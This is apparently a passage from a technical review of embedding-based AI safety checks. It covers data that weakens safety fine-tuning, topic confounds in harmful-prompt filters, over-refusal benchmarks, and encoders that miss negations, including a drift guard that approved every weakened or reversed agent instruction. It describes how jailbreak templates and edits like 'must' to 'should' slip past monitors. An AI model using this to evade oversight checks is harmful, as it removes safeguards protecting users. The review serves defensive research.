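He and colleagues had more success when they compared examples by their gradients. An example's gradient, g(z), is the direction in which training on example z would adjust the model's weights. The method still worked badly with harmful anchors alone. On Dolly, another collection of everyday instructions, training on the 100 examples closest to the anchors led to a harmful-answer rate of 4.9%, while training on the 100 furthest from them led to 47.9%.

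They then added a second set of anchors, which had the same harmful instructions but paired them with safe responses. The new score was

score(z) = g(z) · g_harm − g(z) · g_safe

where g_harm and g_safe are the average gradients of the two sets. The 100 highest-scoring Dolly examples now led to a rate of 53.3% and the 100 lowest-scoring to 17.5%. On Alpaca, the corresponding rates were 66.5% and 3.8%.

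The second set probably helps because the formula is equivalent to g(z) · (g_harm − g_safe), so anything the two averages have in common cancels out. Both sets contain the same instructions, so what remains is mainly the difference between complying and refusing. Class-RAG's library of safe and unsafe examples gives its classifier a similar contrast, but the classifier has to infer the difference from the examples.

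### Similarity between alignment data and fine-tuning data

Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, asked whether the original safety training also matters. They first found that harmful anchors weren't needed to select examples that weaken safety. They grouped the Alpaca examples into 20 clusters using a model's internal states, and each cluster corresponded to a different question format. Fine-tuning on 100 examples from a cluster of lists weakened safety even more than fine-tuning on the 100 selected using harmful anchors.

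The researchers suspected that safety training wears off faster when it resembles the data used for later fine-tuning. To test this, they taught models with no safety training to follow instructions, then trained them to refuse, using examples from a pool of 7,774 harmful prompts with safe responses. They ranked the pool by average cosine similarity to each later dataset and chose the most similar examples, the least similar or a random selection. Finally, they fine-tuned each model on the later dataset and measured how often it produced unsafe responses.

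The table gives the results with 5,000 safety examples. SAMSum is a set of 16,000 chat conversations with summaries. The "before" column averages the results for the models that the researchers prepared for four later datasets.

| Model | Safety examples chosen | Unsafe before | After Alpaca | After SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Most similar | 7.0% | 44.7% | 39.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | Least similar | 6.7% | 39.7% | 35.7% |
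| Llama-2-13B | Most similar | 16.7% | 52.8% | 80.3% |
| Llama-2-13B | Least similar | 10.3% | 48.7% | 70.0% |

Hsiung and colleagues highlight the largest gap in the table, 10.33 percentage points for the 13-billion-parameter model on SAMSum. But the versions of that model already differed in safety by about six points, on average, before the later fine-tuning, so safety training wearing off can't explain the whole gap. The smaller model gives a cleaner comparison because its versions were almost equally safe at the start. Its gaps were 5.0 points on Alpaca and 3.3 on SAMSum.

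Those gaps are small enough that chance could explain either one, but the overall pattern is more convincing. The study covers four models, four later datasets and two amounts of safety data. In the 32 comparisons without any extra defence, the less similar safety data gave the safer result 31 times. The exception was the smaller Llama model after fine-tuning on openly harmful examples, where the most similar safety data did slightly better.

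The kind of similarity that causes the effect is less clear. The clusters followed question format, so the ranking may also have sorted the safety examples by layout or length. Researchers could test this by rewriting the same refusals in several formats and checking whether format alone changes how long the safety training lasts.

Hsiung and colleagues propose an audit based on these scores for companies that let customers fine-tune their models. The company would keep several versions of a model, each trained on different safety data, and compare a customer's dataset with each version's safety data. It would then fine-tune the version whose safety data is least similar, or refuse the job if every version looks risky. They also advise companies to keep their safety data private so that an attacker can't build a similar dataset.

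Using the similarity score to choose between versions seems reasonable, since the comparison takes little compute and the effect is fairly consistent. Refusing a customer because of a high score is harder to justify, because similarity accounts for only a few points of the damage in most cases. Other measures had larger effects. Using the whole pool of safety examples, regardless of similarity, reduced the smaller Llama model's rate of unsafe responses after training on Alpaca to 32.3%, lower than with any selection of 5,000 examples. Mixing a small share of safety examples into the Alpaca data reduced the rate from 39.7% to 17.3% for the version with the least similar safety data, and from 44.7% to 27.7% for the version with the most similar.

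## Harmful and legitimate texts on the same topic

Alanova and colleagues' filter wrongly flagged 55 of the 100 harmless prompts in JailbreakBench when it used its full library and a loose threshold. Those prompts are unusually hard for such a filter because each shares a topic with one of the harmful prompts in the set.

A request to deploy ransomware and a request to analyse it are both likely to mention encryption, network drives and backups. The words that surround "ransomware" on the web are also much the same whether a criminal or a security analyst wrote them. When developers train an encoder on queries paired with relevant documents, an article on how ransomware spreads is a correct match for both requests, so training moves both of their embeddings towards the article's embedding. *CG-Probes* (Řeháček, Dušek and colleagues, 2026), a study of searches by cancer patients, identifies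 this kind of training as an obstacle to reading risk from embeddings.

Suppose a filter's library holds a request to deploy ransomware. In the toy model with p = 0.6, q = 0.1 and r = 0.3, the analyst's request scores 0.6 against it, even if the two share no wording. A harmful request on another topic, which shares only the type of action, scores 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter blocks the analyst's request and lets the harmful one through.

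### How researchers build matched pairs

Researchers write matched pairs of harmful and harmless texts, with the same topic and much of the same phrasing, to test whether a system responds to harm or only to topic.

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) is designed to identify language models that refuse harmless questions because the questions sound dangerous. It contains 25 clearly safe questions of each of ten kinds, including questions about historical events, video games and fictional characters. These questions use words that often appear in unsafe ones. It also contains clearly unsafe counterparts, made by changing the safe questions as little as possible. For example, a question about killing a Python process (a running computer program) becomes one about killing a person. There are 250 safe questions but only 200 unsafe ones, because each unsafe question about discrimination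 or privacy is the counterpart of two safe ones.

Language models can make the same mistake as a cosine filter. Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe questions, and GPT-4 refused 6.4%. Röttger and colleagues argue that the models refused because they are too sensitive to particular words.

*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) pairs each of its 100 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic, but the wording varies more. One harmful request asks for a business plan for a fake charity that keeps the donations. Its counterpart asks for a description of businesses that have illegally profited from charitable donations. Chao and colleagues acknowledge that some of the harmless requests are borderline and that AI companies might disagree about whether to refuse them, so some of the 55 false alarms may be less clearly wrong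 than others.

Developers also use matched pairs for training, which requires far more pairs. In *The Safety Operator*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2026) used a language model to expand JailbreakBench to 300 pairs, then divided them into three sets with similar mixtures of harm and difficulty. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a safety classifier whose developers wrote a detailed policy and generated a harmless counterpart for every harmful subcategory in it. Each counterpart keeps the topic and the dangerous-sounding vocabulary but has a legitimate setting, such as teaching, journalism or defensive security.

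When a language model generates pairs of harmful and harmless texts, it may write the harmful ones a little longer or more formally, and a classifier can then learn the style instead of the harm. Řeháček and colleagues told their model to preserve each query's length and register, and used a different family of models to select the test queries. These precautions reduce the risk but can't eliminate it.

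### How close the pairs score

Kim, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Safe-Embed*, measured the cosine between the two halves of each XSTest pair with 11 encoders. They wrote 50 more unsafe questions so that all 250 safe ones had their own counterpart. Because encoders give very different scores to unrelated texts, they rescaled each cosine:

normalised cosine = (cosine − m) / (1 − m)

where m is the encoder's average cosine for random pairs of prompts. A typical random pair now scores 0 and an identical pair scores 1. The adjustment matters a lot here, since m ranged from 0.09 for one encoder to 0.72 for another. In pairs where a safe setting makes the difference, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and the smallest Sentence-T5 encoder had similar normalised averages of 0.61 and 0.64. Those correspond to raw cosines of about 0.66 and 0.90.

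Averaged over the encoders, the most similar pairs were about history (0.64), such as a question about why Hitler attacked Poland and one about why he was right to. Pairs that differ in setting, such as stealing a car in a video game and stealing a real one, averaged 0.59. Pairs that differ in the target of an action, such as gutting a fish and gutting a human, averaged 0.49. Pairs based on homonyms averaged 0.42, and those based on figures of speech averaged 0.36.

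Kim and colleagues conclude that encoders handle homonyms and figurative language well but context poorly. A simpler explanation is that the low-scoring pairs often differ in topic as well. Killing a computer program and killing a person share a verb but are very different topics, so an encoder that detects only topic would separate them. The historical questions share the same topic, so an encoder has to represent the specific request in each to tell them apart.

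Changing any word in a text moves its embedding somewhat, so the study is not quite right to treat a lower cosine similarity as a sign that an encoder captures more about safety. To show that an encoder responds to the harm, researchers would have to compare each harmful edit with a harmless edit of the same size.

Kim and colleagues also had GPT-4 write five safe variants of each of 939 harmful prompts, changing only a small part each time, and recorded the variant with the highest cosine similarity to the original. Its normalised cosine averaged between 0.57 and 0.73, depending on the encoder. In Sentence-T5, the only encoder family that came in several sizes, larger models did slightly better, with the average falling from 0.68 for the smallest to 0.60 for the largest.

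### Stated actions and hidden motives

In all of these pairs, the harmful text differs in meaning from the harmless one. A reader can tell that running a fake charity differs from describing charity fraud, but cosine similarity gives that difference too little weight. Because the difference is in the text itself, better training or a different way of reading the embedding could help. In *Steering Frozen LLMs*, for example, Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that adding safety-specific features to an ordinary embedding made XSTest's safe and unsafe questions easier to separate.

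Other cases are harder because two people send exactly the same text for different reasons. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) collects such cases to study how users perceive refusals. One query is about common methods of preventing network intrusions. In the benign scenario, the person asking is an IT specialist strengthening a company's defences. In the malicious one, the person plans to break into corporate networks and wants to know which defences to get around. Another query is about the documents needed to verify someone's identity, and it comes from either a notary preparing for a signing or an identity thief.

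To build the collection, the researchers had GPT-4o write neutral queries, each with a benign and a malicious scenario. GPT-4o then checked that each scenario conveyed the intended motive, and six people labelled every combination of query and scenario. The researchers kept a query only if at least five of the six agreed on the motive in both scenarios, which left 45 queries. The labellers could judge the motive so consistently because they had read the scenario, whereas a filter receives only the query.

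An encoder gives identical texts identical embeddings, so any score computed from those embeddings is also identical. Suppose 1,000 people send the same question about network intrusions and ten of them are planning a break-in. A filter that uses this score must flag all 1,000 or none, unless it chooses at random. If it flags a random half, it catches about five of the ten and blocks about 495 of the others. In every case its expected true-positive and false-positive rates are equal, so its AUROC is 0.5. The same is true of a model judge or a human reviewer who sees only the text.

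Most requests fall between these two situations. Criminals and analysts may phrase their questions differently on average, in which case the text is weak evidence of motive. People can also state a motive, but an attacker can copy a legitimate one. In *Reflex-Guard*, Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026) describe a filter that treats phrases such as "As a researcher" and "For educational purposes" as possible signs of an attack, because a known attack method uses them. They accept that legitimate prompts contain the same phrases, so when it finds one, the filter only adjusts its threshold.

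Training on matched pairs doesn't solve the problem of hidden motives. The HaloGuard paper describes the two texts in each pair as differing in intent, but they must also differ in wording, or the classifier would have nothing to learn from. It therefore learns to recognise intent only when the user reveals it.

A service that needs to know the motive has to look beyond the request, for instance at earlier messages or whether the account belongs to a verified security company. It can also give an answer that is acceptable whoever is asking. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, 480 people each took on benign and malicious motives and rated a chatbot's replies. Replies that gave general information without actionable details reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with flat refusals, and the assigned motive had almost no effect on the ratings. The experiment measured satisfaction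 rather than harm, so it does not show that such replies are safe.

### Scoring responses against an average safe response

Safety teams also check a model's responses, where researchers can control tightly for topic by comparing a safe and an unsafe response to the same prompt. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction*, used this design to test a rule that averages the embeddings of known safe responses, then scores a new response by its cosine with that average. The rule requires no unsafe examples, which can be sensitive or expensive to collect. An existing detector of sleeper agents (models that misbehave only when a trigger appears) uses this rule, but in its tests the triggered responses also differed in topic from the safe ones.

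#### Why safe examples are not enough

Suppose every embedding has length 1, and let μₛ and μᵤ be the average embeddings of safe and unsafe responses. The difference between the average score of a safe response and that of an unsafe one is

gap = ( |μₛ|² − μᵤ · μₛ ) / |μₛ|

The rule works on average only if the gap is positive. The formula contains μᵤ, so the gap's sign depends on the unsafe responses, which the team hasn't looked at.

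Kadadekar proves that no amount of safe data can show whether safe or unsafe responses score higher on average. The proof compares two cases with identical safe responses. Suppose the average safe embedding has length 0.8, which makes the mean safe score 0.8. In the first case, three-quarters of the unsafe embeddings point in the same direction as this average and a quarter point the opposite way. Their mean score is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, so safe responses score 0.3 higher. In the second case, the split is 95% to 5%. The mean unsafe score is then 0.9, so unsafe responses score 0.1 higher. A team with only safe examples can't tell the two cases apart.

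Something like the second world does occur, although real unsafe responses don't lie along a single line. In Kadadekar's data, the safe and unsafe averages had a cosine similarity between 0.825 and 0.999, as expected if topic makes up most of each embedding. The sign of the gap then depends largely on which group is clustered more tightly around their shared direction, and that was often the unsafe group. Unsafe responses can therefore be more similar to the average safe response than safe responses are.

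Subtracting one average from the other avoids this problem. The score becomes z · (μₛ − μᵤ), where z is the new response's embedding, and the gap becomes |μₛ − μᵤ|², which can't be negative. Whatever the two averages have in common cancels out, as it did when He and colleagues added safe anchors to their harmful ones. A positive gap doesn't guarantee that the score ranks individual responses well, so Kadadekar measured the ranking separately.

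The proof also holds if the labels are swapped, so it applies to Wong and colleagues' comparison of prompts with an average unsafe prompt, but not to filters that look for the single closest entry in a library.

#### Results on three datasets

Kadadekar used responses from three public datasets. Kadadekar kept only the BeaverTails prompts that had both safe and unsafe responses, and the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs in which one response to a prompt was safe and the other unsafe. People labelled both of these datasets. A panel of language models labelled the third, Aegis 2.0, and its prompts were not matched, so its results are only supporting evidence.

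Two of the four encoders were Sentence-BERT models. The other two were Qwen2.5 language models, which Kadadekar used as encoders by averaging their internal states over the response. No prompt had responses in both the training and test sets. The table gives AUROCs, with ranges across the four encoders. The last column is for the score based on the difference between the two averages.

| Dataset | Safe average | Response length | Style features | Safe minus unsafe |
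|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 0.509–0.545 | 0.529 | 0.561 | 0.588–0.622 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.457–0.501 | 0.595 | 0.640 | 0.668–0.738 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 0.358–0.405 | 0.554 | 0.615 | 0.754–0.793 |

On the two human-labelled datasets, similarity to the average safe response performed close to chance, with AUROCs of 0.457 to 0.545. The difference between the safe and unsafe averages scored 0.588 to 0.738 on the same embeddings, so the embeddings contain information about safety. On Aegis, similarity to the safe average ranked responses backwards more often than not. Reversing the score would help there, but a team would need unsafe examples to know that, and the same change would make results worse on BeaverTails.

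Counting characters did better than the safe average with every encoder on PKU-SafeRLHF and Aegis, and about as well on BeaverTails. A classifier using 12 surface features, such as punctuation, capital letters and lists, beat the safe average everywhere. The difference score beat both the character count and the classifier, which suggests that it reflects more than length and simple style. Removing responses that opened with a refusal changed its AUROCs by at most 0.015, so it wasn't just detecting refusals.

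Kadadekar also set a threshold for each score, intended to let through no more than 5% of unsafe responses, and measured the share of safe responses that passed. With an uninformative score, about 5% of safe responses would pass.

| Dataset | Accepted, safe average | Accepted, safe minus unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 3.7–8.2% | 6.7–9.5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 3.9–6.1% | 15.3–26.3% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 0.4–4.5% | 18.9–29.1% |

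The difference score is clearly better on two datasets, but it would still reject at least 70% of safe responses, so Kadadekar recommends it for diagnosis rather than as a filter.

#### Using unlabelled responses as the reference

A team without unsafe examples could try subtracting the average of all its traffic, which contains some unsafe responses. If μₘ is that average and π is the share of unsafe responses in it, then, provided that the safe responses in the traffic resemble the team's labelled ones,

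μₛ − μₘ = π(μₛ − μᵤ)

The difference vector points in the right direction, but its length shrinks in proportion to π, the fraction of responses that are unsafe. When π is 5%, the vector has only a twentieth of the length it would have if every response were unsafe, and small mismatches between the two samples of safe responses can obscure it.

The experiments confirmed that unlabelled responses make a worse reference when fewer of them are unsafe. AUROCs were between 0.563 and 0.710 when 29% to 57% of the responses were unsafe, and between 0.460 and 0.563 when 5% were. A reference made from labelled unsafe responses, as many as the 5% samples contained (80 to 634), gave AUROCs of 0.571 to 0.791. In ordinary use, unsafe responses are probably much rarer than 5%, so a small labelled set is more useful than a large unlabelled one.

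The difference score also carried over to new data to some extent. Kadadekar computed the averages on one dataset and tested them on another in 24 combinations. The score beat guessing in all 24, with AUROCs of 0.532 to 0.698. The study used only English responses and tested only comparisons with averages. Methods that model the full spread of safe responses could do better without unsafe examples.

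### How topic inflates test results

A test set can hide a system's failure to separate harmful from harmless texts on the same topic if its harmful and harmless items cover different topics. If the harmful prompts concern weapons and fraud and the harmless ones concern recipes and homework, a system that detects only topic will get a nearly perfect score, even though it can't separate weapon-making from military history.

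Kadadekar measured the size of this effect by predicting whether a response was unsafe from the embedding of its prompt alone, using the averages for safe and unsafe cases. On the full datasets, this gave AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.73 for BeaverTails and 0.74 to 0.83 for PKU-SafeRLHF. Some prompts receive unsafe responses far more often than others, so a measure meant to assess response safety can reach an AUROC of 0.83 without using the response.

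When Kadadekar restricted the data to matched prompts, the AUROCs fell to between 0.52 and 0.55 for BeaverTails and to exactly 0.50 for PKU-SafeRLHF, where both responses in a pair have the same prompt. Ensuring that no prompt appeared in both the training and test sets had not been enough. It stops a classifier from memorising individual prompts, but prompts on dangerous topics remain more common among the unsafe cases in both sets. On Aegis, prompts alone still gave AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.65 in the main comparison, so part of the difference score's high AUROC there may come from topic.

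Řeháček and colleagues found a similar effect when they tried to measure three kinds of risk in Czech searches about cancer. To find a direction for each risk, they subtracted the embeddings of low-risk queries from those of high-risk ones and averaged the differences. For medical and psychological urgency, they mostly subtracted a query on the same topic, such as a mild symptom from a dangerous one. For the third risk, how emotionally sensitive a subject is, they had no such pairs and usually subtracted the average of all low-risk queries.

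Topic accounted for 12% and 22% of the variation in the two urgency scores but 81% of the variation in the sensitivity score. That contrast exaggerates the benefit of matching, because sensitivity depends partly on the topic itself. A question about dying is sensitive however the patient words it. Řeháček and colleagues regard the result as a limitation of their pairs, not as proof that embeddings contain no direction for sensitivity.

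They also ran a control that the XSTest comparison lacked. They changed a query's risk level while keeping its topic, and separately paraphrased it while keeping its risk level. Changing the risk level moved the medical score 3.7 times as far as paraphrasing did, and the psychological score 6.2 times as far. For sensitivity, the ratio was only 1.9. A team testing a harm score could do the same with pairs like those in JailbreakBench.

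### When embeddings separate harmful prompts well

Other researchers report that embeddings identify harmful prompts very well. Ahmed and colleagues trained small classifiers on the output of a compact encoder, using 30,568 prompts from five sources. Their system caught 95.9% of harmful prompts and took 38 milliseconds per prompt, compared with 255 for the language-model classifier Llama Guard 2. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) uses averages, as Kadadekar did, but first fine-tunes the underlying representations on harmful and harmless examples. Once adapted to each dataset, its detector was more accurate than Llama Guard 3 on four benchmarks.

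Language models' internal states can separate harmful from harmless prompts even better than encoder embeddings can. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (2025) reports an AUROC of 0.98 on WildJailbreak, a collection of direct requests and jailbreak attempts.

These results are compatible with Kadadekar's. All three systems learned from labelled examples of both harmful and legitimate text, so none had to infer a direction from one class alone. In Kadadekar's study too, adding unsafe examples made the same embeddings much more useful. The tests also measure something different, because a classifier given a mixed collection of prompts can use topic and attack format as well as the requested action. Ahmed and colleagues' system did worse when an attack split a harmful request into pieces and placed them in a harmless-looking template.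 To catch those prompts, they had to lower the threshold from 0.25 to 0.03, which would also flag more harmless ones.

Filtering by topic is reasonable for much of a general chatbot's traffic, since most people never ask about nerve agents or ransomware. But a low overall error rate can hide a high error rate on a small group of requests. Suppose a service receives a million harmless requests, 10,000 of them on dangerous topics. A filter that flags half of those 10,000 and none of the others has a false-positive rate of 0.5%, which most operators would consider good. Yet it refuses half of the legitimate questions that toxicologists, security analysts and historians of war ask about these topics. An operator can detect this only by measuring false positives separately on harmless requests about dangerous topics.

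## Negations, antonyms and other small edits that reverse meaning

Opposite instructions can differ by only one word, whereas two questions on the same topic usually differ by several. The encoder in one production system gave a cosine similarity of 0.9608 to two instructions for a clinic, one beginning "Withhold the study drug" and the other "Administer the study drug."

### Why opposites score so close

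Antonyms appear in similar contexts, because people raise and lower the same doses, prices and blinds. Synonyms do too, so context alone does little to help an encoder place "raise" nearer to "increase" than to "lower".

Negating a sentence leaves nearly all of its words unchanged. "Not" occurs in texts on every subject, so it rarely helps an encoder pick out the right match in contrastive training. "It is safe in pregnancy" and "It is not safe in pregnancy" are both relevant answers to the query "Is this drug safe in pregnancy?"

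*Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) reports that, in the kind of text encoder that matches captions with images, adding "not" to a phrase moved its embedding by 31% of the embedding's length. If both embeddings have length 1, a distance of d between them means a cosine of 1 − d²/2, which here is about 0.95. The shifts for different phrases pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.62 between them. The encoder therefore represents "not" fairly consistently, but adding the word lowers cosine similarity only slightly.

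### An early result from biomedical text

In *Neural sentence embedding models for semantic similarity estimation in the biomedical domain* (2021, first appeared in 2019), Blagec, Xu and colleagues measured the problem in sentences from medical research. They trained several kinds of encoder on 1.7 million biomedical articles. The best encoder's scores correlated at 0.82 with experts' ratings of 100 sentence pairs, so it worked well by the usual test.

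The researchers then wrote opposites of some of the sentences. They negated 13 and replaced key words with antonyms in seven, for example changing "induces premature senescence" to "inhibits premature senescence". For comparison, they used 11 pairs that experts had rated at least 3.5 out of 4 for similarity. With all six encoders, the average cosine between the original sentences and either kind of opposite was higher than the average for the similar pairs. The best encoder's averages were 0.93 for negations, 0.97 for antonyms and 0.65 for the similar pairs.

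Blagec and colleagues did not test for statistical significance because they had so few pairs, and encoders have improved a great deal since. Their comparison also confounds meaning with wording, which more pairs would not fix. The similar sentences came from different passages and used different words, while each opposite copied nearly every word of its original. The encoders may have been responding to wording rather than specifically missing negation. The same doubt applies to Mahajan and colleagues' comparison of antonyms with paraphrases.

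### Changing one word at a time

*Revealing the Blind Spot of Sentence Encoder Evaluation by HEROS* (Chiang, Chuang and colleagues, 2023) used 60 encoders to compare 1,000 sentences from Reddit comments with several slightly edited versions of each. Each edit either replaced one word with a synonym, an antonym, a random word or a misspelling, or negated the sentence.

The encoders' training data mattered most. Those trained only on questions and answers were insensitive to negation, as the example about pregnancy would suggest. Most of those trained on paraphrase data were very sensitive to negation and antonyms, because that data included contradictory sentences as examples of wrong matches. A third group was trained on every available collection, 1.17 billion pairs in all, and the collections with contradictions made up only 0.24% of the total. Most of these encoders scored a sentence as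 closer to its negation than to a version with one word replaced by a synonym. That comparison slightly favours the negation, since adding "not" keeps all the original words and a synonym replaces one, but this can't explain the differences between groups.

Newer encoders do better, but not reliably. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, took sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity and used a program to negate the first sentence of each. When people had rated a pair as nearly equivalent, eight recent encoders placed the first sentence closer to its paraphrase than to its negation 77% of the time on average. When the paraphrase changed or omitted some important information, the negation was closer 52% of the time.

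Numbers cause similar trouble. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 encoders on 1,000 financial questions, each with two answers that differed only in a number. For example, one question asks who owns over 15% of a company, and one answer gives an investor a 20% stake while the other gives a 5% stake. Averaged across several number formats, the encoders scored the correct answer higher 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Encoders built on large language models averaged 56% and older designs 51%. With four-digit numbers, the overall average was exactly 50%. This task is harder than noticing that a number has changed, because the encoder also has to represent that 20 is more than 15. Safety checks often need that comparison, for instance to tell a safe dose from a lethal one.

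### A guard that approved everything

In August 2026, *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) examined software that makes decisions by comparing a cosine with a fixed threshold. Some of it comes from LlamaIndex and LangChain, two widely used toolkits for building applications on language models. The main survey covers these four components, with their thresholds given as cosines.

| Component | Threshold | Decision |
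|---|---|---|
| Drift guard in a production system | 0.60 | Does a rewritten instruction still mean the same? |
| LlamaIndex answer evaluator | 0.80 | Is an answer correct? |
| LangChain redundancy filter | 0.95 | Does a document repeat another? |
| Semantic cache | 0.80 | Can the system reuse a stored answer? |

A wider keyword search found 36 places in code that might contain such a rule. Frias read 11 of them and confirmed that nine do, with thresholds from 0.30 to 0.95. This shows that the rule is in use but not how common it is.

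AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, may rewrite their own instructions as they go. A drift guard compares each new version with the original and raises an alarm if they differ too much. Frias tested the production guard on 56 edits that broke an instruction's meaning, including the change from "withhold" to "administer". The guard caught none of them, because the cosine similarity between the edited and original instructions ranged from 0.832 to 0.9997, far above the alarm threshold of 0.60.

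The guard also accepted all 15 faithful rewrites in the test, which scored between 0.869 and 0.993, so it approved everything. A higher threshold would not have helped much, because the score ranges for broken and faithful instructions overlap almost completely. Frias measured how well a threshold separates the two using balanced accuracy, the average of the share of broken instructions caught and the share of faithful ones accepted. Approving everything scores 0.5, and even a threshold chosen using the test data scored no more than 0.58.

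The guard had a worse weakness than negation. The next table gives its AUROCs for four kinds of edit. The second set was written in a separate session, without access to the first set or the code.

| Edit | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Weakened obligation ("must" to "should") | 0.000 | 0.125 |
| Changed quantity or unit | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| Negation | 0.433 | 0.442 |
| Deleted constraint | 0.480 | 0.467 |

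In the first set, every instruction with a weakened obligation scored closer to the original than every faithful rewrite did. "Must" and "should" take the same place in a sentence and occur beside the same words, so this is the antonym problem in a stronger form. Changing "must" to "should" in an instruction to ask before deleting files gives an agent some room to decide for itself whether to ask. A team that tests its guard only with negations would miss this failure.

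The exact figures are uncertain because both sets were small and their broken instructions covered several kinds of edit. The first set had 26 broken instructions and five faithful ones, and the second had 30 and ten. But the order is much the same in both sets, and weakened obligations and changed quantities did far worse than negation in both.

The toolkit components also failed when Frias ran them at their default thresholds on other test pairs. Depending on the encoder, the answer evaluator accepted between 42.5% and 85% of wrong answers. When two documents disagreed, the redundancy filter dropped one of them between 20% and 90% of the time. None of the four test suites Frias checked contained a pair of texts with similar wording and opposite meanings, so the developers' own tests could not have revealed the problem.

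### Separating meaning from wording

An AUROC near zero suggests that an encoder gets meaning backwards. Frias made a similar claim but withdrew it after finding that the comparison behind it had the same flaw as Blagec and colleagues' early test. The claim was based on 180 sentence comparisons, in all of which reversing a sentence's meaning moved its embedding less than restating it faithfully, by a factor of 2.6 to 10.3.

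The flaw arises because people usually change far fewer words when they reverse a text than when they restate it. Frias measured lexical overlap as the number of distinct words that appear in both texts divided by the number that appear in either. Natural reversals had an overlap of about 0.72 with the original, and full restatements about 0.06. A test built from naturally written pairs therefore compares similarly worded opposites with differently worded equivalents.

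Frias used a two-by-two design that crossed meaning with wording. Each original text had four variants. Two kept its meaning and two reversed it, and in each case one variant stayed close to the original wording and the other departed from it. The two tasks were to tell whether two hypotheses are the same and whether a constraint survives a rewrite. Each task had ten originals, and pairing them with their variants gave ten pairs per cell in each task, or 80 in total. Frias matched the overlap of the variants before running any encoder, so that the choice of pairs could not favour one encoder.

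The toy model of topic, action and wording shows why the design matters. With p = 0.6, q = 0.1 and r = 0.3, the variants have these cosines with the original.

| | Close wording | Distant wording |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Opposite meaning | 0.9 | 0.6 |

A naive test set contains only reversals that keep most of the original's wording, which score 0.9, and restatements that change most of it, which score 0.7. Every reversal scores higher than every restatement, so the AUROC is 0 and the encoder appears to rank meaning backwards. But if researchers compare only texts that share the same amount of wording with the original, whether a lot or a little, the restatements score higher than the reversals and the same encoder has an AUROC of 1.

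A threshold can't use this ability. A threshold of 0.95 works for close wording and 0.65 works for distant wording, but whoever sets the threshold doesn't know in advance which kind of text the filter will receive. Over all four variants, no single threshold has a balanced accuracy above 0.75.

Frias's results followed this pattern, though less cleanly. The study tested nine configurations of seven encoders on both tasks, for 18 results. With naive pairs, the AUROC was exactly 0 in 13 of them and at most 0.040 in the rest. With overlap held equal, it ranged from 0.440 to 0.815. The drift guard's own configuration scored 0.535 on one task and 0.440 on the other, no better than guessing. The two strongest encoders, BGE and mxbai, did much better, ranking a paraphrase above a full reversal with an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.90 when both texts had close wording.

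Wording had a stronger and more uniform effect. All nine configurations distinguished close from distant wording with an AUROC of at least 0.975. Frias also tested the balanced pairs with five thresholds taken from real code or vendors' advice. No combination of encoder, task and threshold had a balanced accuracy above 0.700, and the median was 0.525.

These figures come from a single-author study with only ten pairs per cell. The 95% confidence interval for BGE's best AUROC, 0.900, runs from 0.73 to 1.00, so the study can't rank the encoders precisely. One annotator labelled the pairs, a single language model wrote the texts in one project's style, and Frias audited only one deployed system from end to end. The finding about naive test sets is more reliable, because the effect is very large and follows from a difference in overlap that anyone can measure.

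The balanced design shows what an encoder represents, which is useful when choosing one. The drift guard's failures are still real, because a guard in use receives texts that people and models have edited naturally. In those texts, reversals will usually be close in wording to the original, and many faithful rewrites will not.

#### Three repairs

Frias then tried to repair the drift guard by replacing its encoder with mxbai, one of the two best in the balanced test. On the two sets of instructions from the drift-guard test, the modified guard scored 0.485 and 0.433, where 0.5 is chance. The toy model predicts this, because a single threshold must still cover both kinds of wording even when the encoder is good.

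Another repair combined the cosine with a measure of lexical overlap, so that the rule could require a higher cosine for texts that share more words. Frias had predicted that it would pass. It scored 0.750 on the first set, and a team that tested it only on its own examples would have put it into use, but it scored 0.533 on the second. The relation between wording and meaning had changed, because overlap in faithful rewrites ranged from 0.11 to 0.50 in the first set and from 0.06 to 0.79 in the second.

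The last repair replaced the encoder with a model that reads both texts together and judges whether one contradicts the other. Its AUROC was 0.831 on the first set and 0.533 on the second. The second set has only ten faithful rewrites, so the confidence interval is wide (0.36 to 0.71), and the model may be somewhat better than chance there. Frias concludes that none of the repairs is proven and leaves open whether a better model judge would work.

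### What a reversal does to three safety checks

Suppose a red team is testing a hospital's AI agent. One prompt tells it to administer a study drug to patients who report chest tightness, and another tells it to withhold the drug from them. The two prompts have a cosine similarity of 0.9608, so a duplicate filter with a threshold of 0.95 keeps only the first. The team then loses either the harmful prompt, which is an attack, or the harmless one, which is the control that would show whether the agent refuses every instruction about the drug. Test sets made of matched pairs are especially vulnerable because their writers make the two prompts in each pair as similar as they can.

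In a leak search, a test question might ask for the maximum safe dose of a medicine for an adult of 70 kilograms, while a training question asks the same about an infant of 7 kilograms. The questions have different answers. The training question is probably not a leak by Xin's definition, but it might be by NVIDIA's. A cosine threshold can't apply either definition because the score hardly changes when the number does. A model judge could tell the questions apart, but if the training data contains 100 versions with other body weights, they may fill the list of nearest texts and push out a genuine rewording.

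Suppose a content filter's library of harmful prompts contains a request for a message persuading a relative to stop taking insulin. If a worried user asks for a message persuading a relative not to stop taking insulin, the filter is likely to block the request because it differs from the harmful one by only one word.

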